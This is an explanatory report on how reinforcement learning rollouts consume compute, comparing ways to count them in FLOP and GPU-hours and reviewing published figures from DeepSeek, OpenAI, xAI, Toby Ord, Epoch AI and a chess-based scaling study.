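# Reinforcement learning rollouts as training compute: how they are run, counted and booked

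## How reinforcement learning uses compute, and three ways to count it

A reinforcement learning rollout is a language model's complete attempt at a task, which the developer scores and uses to train the model. Generating rollouts takes the same software as answering customers, and sometimes the same machines, so a developer can record the work as inference (running a model) even though it is part of training. Whether to count rollouts in a model's training compute (the total arithmetic used to make it) matters more as developers use more reinforcement learning.

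### Pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer feeds the model a huge body of existing text, compares its prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Inference is the use of the model to produce text. The model reads a prompt, produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete, all without changing the weights.

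Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining and involves both generating text and updating weights. The developer supplies tasks without solutions to imitate, such as a maths problem with a known final answer or a faulty program with a set of tests. The model, which researchers call the policy in this setting, attempts each task. A checker scores the attempts, and a weight update makes the token choices in the better attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained model trained further with reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

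The important difference for compute is that pretraining uses existing text, while in reinforcement learning the policy has to write the text it is trained on. Every update changes the policy, so the developer has to keep generating new text throughout training.

### One training step

Each step of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used 32 questions, and the policy wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 rollouts. The full run of 10,400 steps therefore produced about 5.3 million rollouts. The limit on each answer was 32,768 tokens, raised to 65,536 for the last part of the run.

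A program then scored each answer. For maths, it compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a score of 1 or 0. For code, it ran test cases. Where no simple program can judge an answer, as with an essay, developers score it with another neural network (a reward model, or a general language model acting as judge), which takes additional compute.

A raw score does not yet tell the trainer what to reinforce, because a correct answer to an easy question means little. DeepSeek turned scores into "advantages" with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the other answers to the same question as the yardstick:

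advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage.

The trainer, the machines that compute gradients and change the weights, now makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The method clips the effect of any one batch and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself. Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the generator, the machines and inference software that produce rollouts, and the next step begins.

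If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward signal, although the generator has used as much compute on it as on any other group of that length. This is common. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a training run on coding tasks that proved too easy. For an average of 55% of the problems, every rollout passed.

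### Why generation runs on inference software

Generating text is the same computation whether it is for a trainer or a customer, and it has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang make this fast by batching requests and by keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache. Training frameworks solve other problems, such as storing gradients and spreading one very large update over many chips. *Agent-R1* (2025) describes inference engines and training frameworks as distinct layers of software that reinforcement learning has to connect into a single loop.

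DeepSeek's system sends the questions to a set of vLLM workers, each with a copy of the policy. Another module runs the reward and reference models over the finished answers, and a training module computes the update. When a module finishes, the system moves its model out of GPU memory to make room for the next.

Generating rollouts takes the same arithmetic per token as serving customers, but the workload differs in some ways. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that a trainer has its whole batch of tasks at the start and can reorder them, while a customer-facing service has to take requests as they come. One slow rollout can also hold up the entire update, whereas a slow answer affects only the customer waiting for it. The generator must also assign the same probabilities to tokens as the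 trainer does, or the update will be subtly wrong.

Newer systems often run rollouts and training on separate machines. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Different chips suit the two jobs, because decoding mostly needs memory bandwidth while training needs arithmetic speed, and large jobs outgrow the spare capacity of any one cluster. The paper's rollout pool mixes accelerators that cost $2.00, $0.67 and $0.22 an hour.

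Using separate machines for generation and training helps most when neither has to wait for the other. In a synchronous system, the trainer idles until the slowest rollout it needs is finished, and then the generator idles during the update. An asynchronous system keeps both running continuously by queueing finished rollouts for the trainer and sending new weights to the generator while it is still producing rollouts. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that a run with this kind of overlap on separate GPUs was about twice as fast as one in which generation and updates took turns on shared GPUs.

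The drawback of asynchronous training is staleness, which means that the trainer learns from rollouts that an older version of the policy began. *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training* (Dong, Goel and Yu, 2026) measured average lags of roughly 1.3 to 3.6 versions across a set of runs with a small model, and Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 versions in one of their runs. Because training tolerates some lag, the generator and trainer can each run at their own pace, exchanging only rollouts and weights. The generator can therefore run in a different cluster from the trainer, or across several.

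### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute here is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token, which in a "mixture of experts" model are only some of its parameters. To process one token, the chip multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with P active parameters uses about 2P FLOP per token. This computation is called a forward pass, and generating a token takes one forward pass.

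Training on a token takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The backward pass uses about twice as much compute as the forward pass, or 4P, because the chip computes one set of gradients for the weights and another to pass back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6P per token. Estimators apply the same rule of thumb to pretraining, as in *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models.

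Now let the generator write D tokens, of which the trainer uses a fraction k:

- generation costs 2PD
- training costs 6kPD
- generation's share of the total is 2PD ÷ (2PD + 6kPD), which simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + 3k)

If the trainer uses every token once, k is 1 and generation takes 25% of the FLOP. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts this way, with 2 parts for the inference engine and 6 for the training engine. At k = 1/3, generation and training take equal shares. At k = 0.1, generation takes 77%.

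So k matters a great deal, but developers seldom publish it. It falls when they drop groups with no signal, or when they deliberately start more rollouts than they need and abandon the slow ones. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they dispatched in one run, but this does not make k equal to 0.4, because k is based on tokens and many of those rollouts were unfinished. Training on the same rollouts several times raises k, possibly above 1.

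The formula ignores attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Attention adds compute to both generation and training, so for long rollouts it raises the total more than it changes the split between them. The formula also omits the compute used to process prompts, which is especially large for agents that take many turns and reread a growing history.

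The extra forward passes matter more. If the trainer compares the policy with a reference model, that model must also process every rollout, which adds 2P per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore puts GRPO at 10P per token, or 8P without a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also gives 10P, rising to 12P if the system recomputes the old policy's token probabilities in a separate pass. At 12P and k = 1, generation accounts for only a sixth of the FLOP, but generation and the other forward passes outside the gradient step together account for half. Classifying all of these passes as inference would therefore move half of the compute out of the training count.

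The compute needed to score rewards varies widely. Checking whether a number matches the correct answer takes almost none, while a judge model may be larger than the policy. The 10P and 12P figures exclude judge calls. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), which uses the same 2-and-6 arithmetic, also excludes optimiser updates, communication between chips and the recomputation some systems use to save memory. FLOPs can also differ in numerical precision. Chen and colleagues generated in an 8-bit number format and trained in a 16-bit one, and Epoch AI's database does not adjust for this difference.

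### Why GPU-hours give a different answer

A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip occupied for one hour, however much arithmetic it does. The number of GPU-hours a job takes is its FLOP divided by the chip's peak speed (in FLOP per hour) and by its utilisation, the fraction of that peak the job achieves. Utilisation differs sharply between generation and training because of decoding.

To write one token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Li and colleagues list the H800, an Nvidia chip, at a peak of 989 trillion operations and 3,350 billion bytes of memory traffic per second, or about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A weight in 16-bit format takes up two bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each sequence it is writing. With a single sequence, that is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak. With 15 sequences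 at once, it reaches 5%. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, arithmetic would become the limit only near 300 sequences, and even that figure is optimistic because the chip must also read each sequence's KV cache, which grows as the rollout gets longer. Training and prefill avoid this problem because they process thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the weights.

If generation runs at 5% utilization and training at 40%, then on identical chips with k = 1, generation needs 2PD ÷ 0.05 = 40PD units of chip time and training needs 6PD ÷ 0.40 = 15PD. Generation therefore takes 40/55, or 73%, of the total chip time. The 40% is the middle of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs. The 5% is an assumption that corresponds to the 15 sequences above.

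| Fraction of tokens trained on (k) | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 73% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 96% |

The claim that most compute goes to sampling can therefore be true in GPU-hours and false in FLOP for the same run, so it is ambiguous without a unit. Engineering papers often report shares of elapsed time, which are different again because some machines can generate samples while others train.

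Actual utilisation can differ from the values assumed here. *BroRL* (2025) went from 16 to 512 samples per prompt on the same hardware and nearly doubled its generation speed, from 36.5 to 72.4 samples a second, because the larger batches kept the arithmetic units busier. *RollArt* (2025) found that some agent tasks involve so much reading and so little writing that generation ran best on the chip with more arithmetic speed, while a maths task ran better on the one with more bandwidth. Training utilisation can also fall well below 40%. In the run where Chen and colleagues discarded most rollouts, 64 trainer GPUs worked at 10.5% utilisation and spent 30% of the time waiting for 192 generator GPUs. With training utilisation at 10% instead of 40%, generation's share of GPU-hours at k = 1 drops from 73% to 40%. The FLOP shares do not change, so FLOP is the better measure when a stable number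 is needed, and GPU-hours are better for showing how the hardware was used.

### By operation, by purpose, by location

Even with the unit settled, people can draw the boundary of "training" in at least three places.

Counting by operation treats only the gradient steps, the 6kPD term, as training. The best reasons for it are that these steps compute the change to the weights and that the figure comes straight from the trainer's logs, in the same form as a pretraining total. Some researchers count this way. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares its methods on "update FLOPs" and notes that generation is not included; *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) adds up six operations per parameter per token at each step. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms that generate similar amounts of text, but in an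 extreme case it fails as a measure of the compute used to make a model. Evolution strategies, one of the methods in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, makes small random changes to the weights, generates text with each variant and learns from the scores without computing a gradient, so a strict count by operation would record no training compute for that run.

Counting by purpose includes all compute used to improve the model: rollouts (including discarded ones), reference passes, reward scoring and gradient steps. The case for it is that the gradient can't be computed without rollouts, and that the total stays the same when a developer moves the work to other machines or software. Its weakness is that the purpose of some compute is unclear. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers, before any reinforcement learning, had several other open models redo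 recorded research steps, and then trained on pairs of better and worse results. Generating those results also served training, though the policy produced none of them in a training loop. Text that a model writes for a customer and that the developer later trains on is also hard to classify, because people disagree about whether it served both purposes from the start or acquired the second one later.

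Counting by location includes everything that ran on the training cluster and nothing else. Its great advantage is that nobody needs to know what the chips were doing, and an outsider can check a number of chips far more easily than a log of operations. Epoch AI's hardware method works from chip-time in this way. For an image model from 2020, multiplying 2,500 chip-days by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

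For a system like DeepSeek's, where the phases take turns in the same GPU memory, a count by location includes the rollouts along with the other phases. When the work is spread across clusters, it misses whatever runs outside the training cluster. *RODS* (2026) trained a small model on eight GPUs for 448 GPU-hours, while a second cluster of eight GPUs used another 448 running a larger model on vLLM to write new practice tasks for the small one. A count by location gives 448 GPU-hours and a count by purpose gives 896. A count by location can also be too high if it includes evaluations or customer requests that happened to run on the training machines. And if an estimator includes a generator's GPU-hours but applies a training utilisation of 40% when the true figure is 5%, the estimate of the generator's FLOP will be eight times too high.

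These differences have legal consequences because lawmakers use compute totals to decide which models fall under stricter duties. A developer can calculate compute before a model is finished and its abilities can be tested, and within a family of models, those trained with more compute fairly predictably score better on benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer might spend 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, with k at one third, so that generation and gradient steps each take half of the reinforcement learning compute. Counting by purpose gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, while counting by operation gives 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Counting by location could give a total above or below the threshold, depending on where the generator is located.

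## What developers have disclosed about reinforcement learning compute since 2024

Two quantities determine how much it matters whether rollouts count as training. The RL share is the fraction of a model's training compute used for reinforcement learning, and the rollout share is the fraction of reinforcement learning compute used to generate attempts. Their product is the fraction of the model's training compute that would be left out of the training count if its developer recorded generation as inference. For example, an RL share of 10% and a rollout share of 50% would leave out 5%. This calculation requires both shares to be in the same unit, and the published figures use several.

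### DeepSeek's GPU-hours

The most usable figures come from DeepSeek, which has published GPU-hours for both the pretraining and the reinforcement learning of one family of models.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the pretrained model on which R1 was built. Pretraining took 2,664,000 hours on H800 chips, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, or 0.2% of the pretraining hours. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning. Part of it involved imitating an R1-series model, and V3's cost table has no entry for training that model, so the table omits some of the reinforcement learning that contributed to V3.

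*DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 H800 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating supervised fine-tuning data. The total, 147,000, is 5.5% of V3's pretraining hours, or 5.0% of all hours from pretraining onward. A figure of about 5% is therefore right if R1-Zero's hours count toward R1, as they do in DeepSeek's cost table. The argument against counting them is that R1's training started again from V3's base weights, so R1 retains none of R1-Zero's weight updates. On that view, the relevant number is R1's own 41,000 hours, or 1.5% of V3's pretraining hours.

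Those 41,000 hours probably include a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, going through them two or three times, which would take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours at 35% utilisation. The 5,000 hours of data creation were nearly all inference, but DeepSeek lists them as a training cost. DeepSeek had a partly trained R1 write several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones, collecting about 600,000 reasoning examples. The table gives no hours for preliminary experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

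DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that cost means V3's 2,664,000 GPU-hours, post-training took over 266,000, at least 1.8 times the R1 total. The pretraining cost might also include V3.2's further pretraining on about 946 billion tokens. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, that would add about 170,000 GPU-hours to pretraining and so only 17,000 to the 10% threshold.

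V3.2's post-training budget covers specialist models as well as the released one. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search by agents. These models then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further reinforcement learning steps. The 10% figure includes all of these stages. As with R1-Zero, this raises the question of how much of the compute for intermediate models to attribute to the released one. DeepSeek has not been consistent about this. R1's cost table includes R1-Zero, while V3's leaves out the R1-series model that V3 was trained to imitate. The published figures for post-training rise from 0.2% to 5.5% to more than 10% of pretraining within a year, but the 0.2% would be higher if it included that R1-series model.

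### One run in two units

The 5% figure for R1 is a share of chip time. The share of arithmetic operations is far smaller, because generation uses little of a chip's capacity. R1-Zero is a good run for converting chip hours to operations because DeepSeek published both its hours and its batch sizes.

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

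R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Their average length can be estimated roughly from examples that DeepSeek later sampled from a partly trained R1, which averaged 6,094 tokens in maths and 7,436 in code. An average of 6,500 tokens per rollout gives about 35 billion tokens. GRPO with a reference model takes ten operations per parameter per token, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

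| | GPU-hours | FLOP (estimated) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.6% |
| R1-Zero relative to pretraining | 3.8% | 0.4% | |

The utilisation column compares each FLOP total with what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. R1-Zero's FLOP total is less certain than its hours because it leaves out attention, which would raise it, and the average rollout length is a guess. Even if the rollouts were twice as long, the run would use only 0.8% as many FLOP as pretraining.

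Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning when it estimates companies' training costs. R1-Zero's utilisation appears to have been slightly below the reinforcement learning range. It can't have been near 20%, because that would require rollouts averaging about 36,500 tokens, and DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 until the last part of the run. If utilisation was 5–20% across all 147,000 GPU-hours of the R1 project, the project used between 0.8% and 3.2% of the FLOP used to pretrain V3.

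Reinforcement learning therefore added very little to the FLOP counted toward a legal threshold for models of early 2025, regardless of how the rollouts were classified. Its share of GPU-hours was larger than its share of FLOP, which matters for costs and hardware use.

### Launch claims for o3 and Grok 4

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with a chart of accuracy against reinforcement learning compute that had no absolute numbers on the compute axis. When it announced o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had increased reinforcement learning training compute by "an additional order of magnitude". Without a starting figure, this increase does not show what share of training compute went to reinforcement learning. If other training compute stayed the same, tenfold growth would raise a share of 0.1% to 1%, or a share of 5% to about a third.

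In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, supposes for the sake of argument that reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3. He uses these figures to illustrate an argument about cost. He cites no measurements to support them, only the widespread belief that o3's reinforcement learning still took much less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP used for pretraining.

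xAI made the highest claim, for Grok 4, which it launched in July 2025. The company wrote that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using more than ten times as much compute as before. A chart from the launch video, which Ord reproduces, suggests that reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining, which would be an RL share of about 50%.

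Other statements from the launch make this harder to interpret. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement learning (RL) compute as Grok 3. The trade magazine R&D World reported Musk as saying that total training compute also grew by an order of magnitude between the two models. If both claims are exact, pretraining compute also grew tenfold, and RL's share of the total did not change. If pretraining compute stayed the same while RL compute grew from a tenth of it to equal it, the total less than doubled, from 1.1 to 2 times pretraining compute. Therefore, either at least one of the claims is loose, or xAI and Musk meant different quantities.

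The reinforcement learning share in xAI's Grok 4 chart depends on the unit and on whether xAI's reinforcement learning total includes the rollout generators. If the chart compares chip time, the share in FLOP could be anywhere from 12% to 57%, based on Epoch AI's utilisation ranges. Grok 4 is evidence that a major developer was willing to use compute for reinforcement learning at roughly the scale of pretraining, but the launch material doesn't support a precise share.

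Outside commentary since then has mostly described the trend. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the labs were concentrating on scaling reinforcement learning compute and that major gains in capability were coming from it. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, goes further and asserts that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at frontier labs. Its main evidence is a statement by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, about a single model, Composer 1.5. It also cites DeepSeek-R1 as support, although reinforcement learning took only about a twentieth as many hours as pretraining, according to R1's published figures.

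### Small budgets and borrowed base models

Reinforcement learning can be a small share of a model's training compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an open model from October 2026 and records about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining, 17,000 of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning, which is 1.4% of the recorded total. The released version is from step 40 of the reinforcement learning run.

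Continued pretraining means that the developers started from an existing model and trained it on more text. The 1.4% excludes the compute behind that original model, and including it would make the RL share smaller still. *Thomson* likewise starts from an open-weight model that had already been instruction-trained, and its own pipeline ends with two stages of reinforcement learning, first on short queries and then on long research tasks. When developers build on an existing model, RL can be a large share of their own compute but a small share of all the compute behind the model.

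The October 2026 table also omits tests, discarded runs, retries and "translation inference", which presumably means running models to translate training text. R1's cost table has a line for inference that produced training data, but the October 2026 table leaves such inference out. Both tables report GPU-hours for open models, but the totals alone don't show that they count different work.

### The rollout share

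*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making generation faster, states that rollouts take over 90% of running time in reinforcement learning. It cites an earlier paper for this number and does not measure it directly, but its own speed measurements make the figure plausible.

In one of their baseline runs, eight AMD MI300 chips generated 8,780 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, each chip was doing about 18 trillion useful operations a second. That is under 2% of an H800's peak, and an even smaller share of the MI300's own peak, which is higher. If the same chips then trained on every token at 40% of the H800's peak, generation would take 88% of the total time and the gradient steps 12%.

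The low speed is partly due to the spread of rollout lengths. When Zhou and colleagues generated answers to three sets of maths problems, more than half ended within a few thousand tokens, but a few ran almost to the limit. In a synchronous system, the other chips sit idle while these long rollouts finish. APRIL starts twice as many rollouts as it needs, 512 instead of 256, and stops as soon as 256 are complete. It saves the unfinished ones and resumes them at the next step, where they supply about 40% of the tokens. Abandoning slow rollouts would lower k, the fraction of generated tokens that reach the trainer, but APRIL avoids this because the trainer eventually uses them.

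The method raised the speed of rollout generation by 22.5% on average. If generation starts at 90% of the running time, that gain shortens the whole run by about a sixth, which saves a lot of money, but generation still takes 88% of the time.

R1-Zero provides a second estimate. Generation accounts for two of its ten operations per parameter per token, so rollouts make up 20% of its FLOP. If the gradient steps and reference passes ran at the 35% utilisation of V3's pretraining, they would have taken about 8,000 of the 101,000 GPU-hours, leaving 92% for generation and everything else, including scoring, idle time and moving models in and out of memory. If they ran at 10%, close to what Chen and colleagues measured on their trainer GPUs, the remainder would be 71%. These remainders are upper limits on generation's share of GPU-hours.

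A third kind of evidence is how developers divide the machines in an asynchronous system. Chen and colleagues gave 192 of their 256 GPUs, or 75%, to the generator. That is a share of reserved hardware, so it includes any time the GPUs spent waiting.

Rollouts therefore account for around a fifth or a quarter of RL compute in FLOP when the trainer uses every token once, and roughly three quarters or more in chip time. For R1, RL took about 5% of the project's GPU-hours, so a 90% rollout share would put rollouts at about 4.5% of the total. In FLOP, even the top of Epoch AI's range puts RL at only around 3% of the total, so a 20% rollout share would put rollouts at about 0.6%.

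| Date | Model or run | Figure | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training is 0.2% of pretraining | GPU-hours | Published hours, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 with R1-Zero | Post-training is 5.5% of pretraining | GPU-hours | Published hours, *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Jan 2025 | R1-Zero | RL is 0.4% of pretraining | FLOP | Estimate from batch sizes in *DeepSeek-R1* |
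| Jan 2025 | R1-Zero | Rollout share of 20% | FLOP | Same estimate |
| Jan 2025 | R1-Zero | Rollout share of at most 71–92% | GPU-hours | Same estimate, with assumed trainer utilisation |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | RL is 10 times o1's | Relative compute | Launch statement, OpenAI |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | RL about equals pretraining | Relative compute | Launch chart, as read by Ord |
| Sep 2025 | RL training in general | Rollout share over 90% | Elapsed time | Earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues |
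| Nov 2025 | o1 and o3 | RL is 1% and 10% of pretraining | Relative compute | Illustration by Ord |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training is over 10% of pretraining | Cost | Published budget, *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| 2026 | Coding run by Chen and colleagues | Rollout share of 75% | Number of GPUs | Published machine split |
| Oct 2026 | Indic reasoning model | RL is 1.4% of recorded training | GPU-hours | Published hours, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |

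### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

RL's share of training compute could grow quickly in 2025 because it started near zero. Whether it keeps growing depends on how much developers gain from each further increase, and Ord argues that they gain little.

OpenAI's two charts for o1 show accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer each question. Both compute axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100. Across that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with extra inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with extra reinforcement learning compute, so the reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute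 would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Ord then checks this against later models. A chart from the o3 launch is consistent with it, showing accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases by four orders of magnitude. In comparisons at different token budgets, o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, as expected if ten times the reinforcement learning improves results as much as three times the inference. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens, but this is weaker evidence because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and assumes another tenfold increase.

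Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small share of training cost. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 added about 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 and raises reinforcement learning's share to 91%. After that, each tenfold increase raises the total nearly tenfold. In November 2025, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. Ord thought reinforcement learning at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was still somewhat short of the scale of pretraining and had room to grow by perhaps another factor of 10 or 100.

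If this is right, RL's share of training compute should rise quickly to about half and much more slowly after that, because developers will then have to enlarge the whole budget or cut pretraining to expand RL further.

The reason for the shallow slope is less clear. Ord connects it to how little a model learns from each rollout, less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as in pretraining. But even a large difference in efficiency, if constant, only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Lengthening rollouts could explain a change in slope. If the average rollout grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. In that case, the slope would depend partly on how developers manage rollout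 length, so they could improve it.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) responds to Ord in detail. Epoch AI agrees with him that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning, but it doubts the figure of 10,000.

One reason is the quality of the data. Ord estimates slopes from a few points on a chart from which OpenAI had removed the compute values. Another version of the chart partly addresses this, because it prints the relative values and confirms the factor of 100. But there are still only a few points, and the training curves come from one company and one type of test.

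Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better methods can steepen the curve. It points to a study of reinforcement learning scaling in which accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with an improved training recipe as with GRPO. If Ord's curve steepened by that much, the required increase would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and reinforcement learning would scale as well as inference. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't establish the slope for a frontier model, but it shows that the slope can change. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient in 2024, when it was a small share of the cost. Epoch AI thinks there has probably been considerable progress since, much of it from better and more varied tasks.

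Reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference, so the gain on those tasks cannot be expressed as an equivalent increase in inference. Ord and Epoch AI agree that much of this benefit comes from letting the model make productive use of longer outputs.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December, at roughly a third of the cost. The estimate concerns what customers pay, but some of the same savings apply to rollouts. When tokens become cheaper to generate, a developer can do the same reinforcement learning run for less or spend the saving on more rollouts.

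### A scaling law from chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, examines how much of a fixed budget should go to reinforcement learning. Answering this for large language models would require many expensive training runs, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move reasoning, and then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct.

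Researchers combined different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) in 36 pairings. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share of compute rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A poorly pretrained model gained little from RL, so at first it was better to keep pretraining. As the gains from more pretraining shrank, RL became the better use of additional compute.

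They then fitted a formula to all the runs:

puzzle accuracy = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ of RL compute − log₁₀ of a reference amount)

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and f converts it into the expected accuracy after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the reference amount. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. More pretraining therefore raises both the accuracy expected at the reference amount and the gain from further reinforcement learning.

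The researchers used the formula to search for the best split without training more models. They tried 400 splits at each of 260 budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, for 13 model sizes. The best RL share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

These shares are measured in FLOP and include rollouts. Shares of GPU-hours may be very different. According to the paper, 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on H200 chips. Even if every rollout had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the run would have used only about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1% of what those chips could do in that time. Unless pretraining such a small model was just as inefficient, the best split in FLOP would give reinforcement learning well over 28% of the chip time.

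The shares above are for solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When the goal was to solve it at least once in 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped much less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

Ord's estimates also imply an optimal share of training compute for reinforcement learning (RL). Drawing on two earlier studies, Ord estimates that 100 times more pretraining gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference, and hence about 1,000,000 times more RL. A tenfold increase in pretraining therefore gives about three times the gain of a tenfold increase in RL. If the two gains are logarithmic and add together, the best split of a fixed compute budget is proportional to these gains, with three parts for pretraining and one part, or 25%, for RL. If better methods have doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, as Epoch AI's example suggests they might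 have, RL's best share rises to 40%.

The closeness of 25% to the chess result may well be a coincidence. Ord's inputs are rough, and his simple sum ignores both the interaction found in the chess experiments and the compute needed to serve the model after training. His estimate does show that RL can have poor returns and still warrant a substantial share of training compute. Both estimates are well above the share that R1's GPU hours imply and below the parity with pretraining that xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4.

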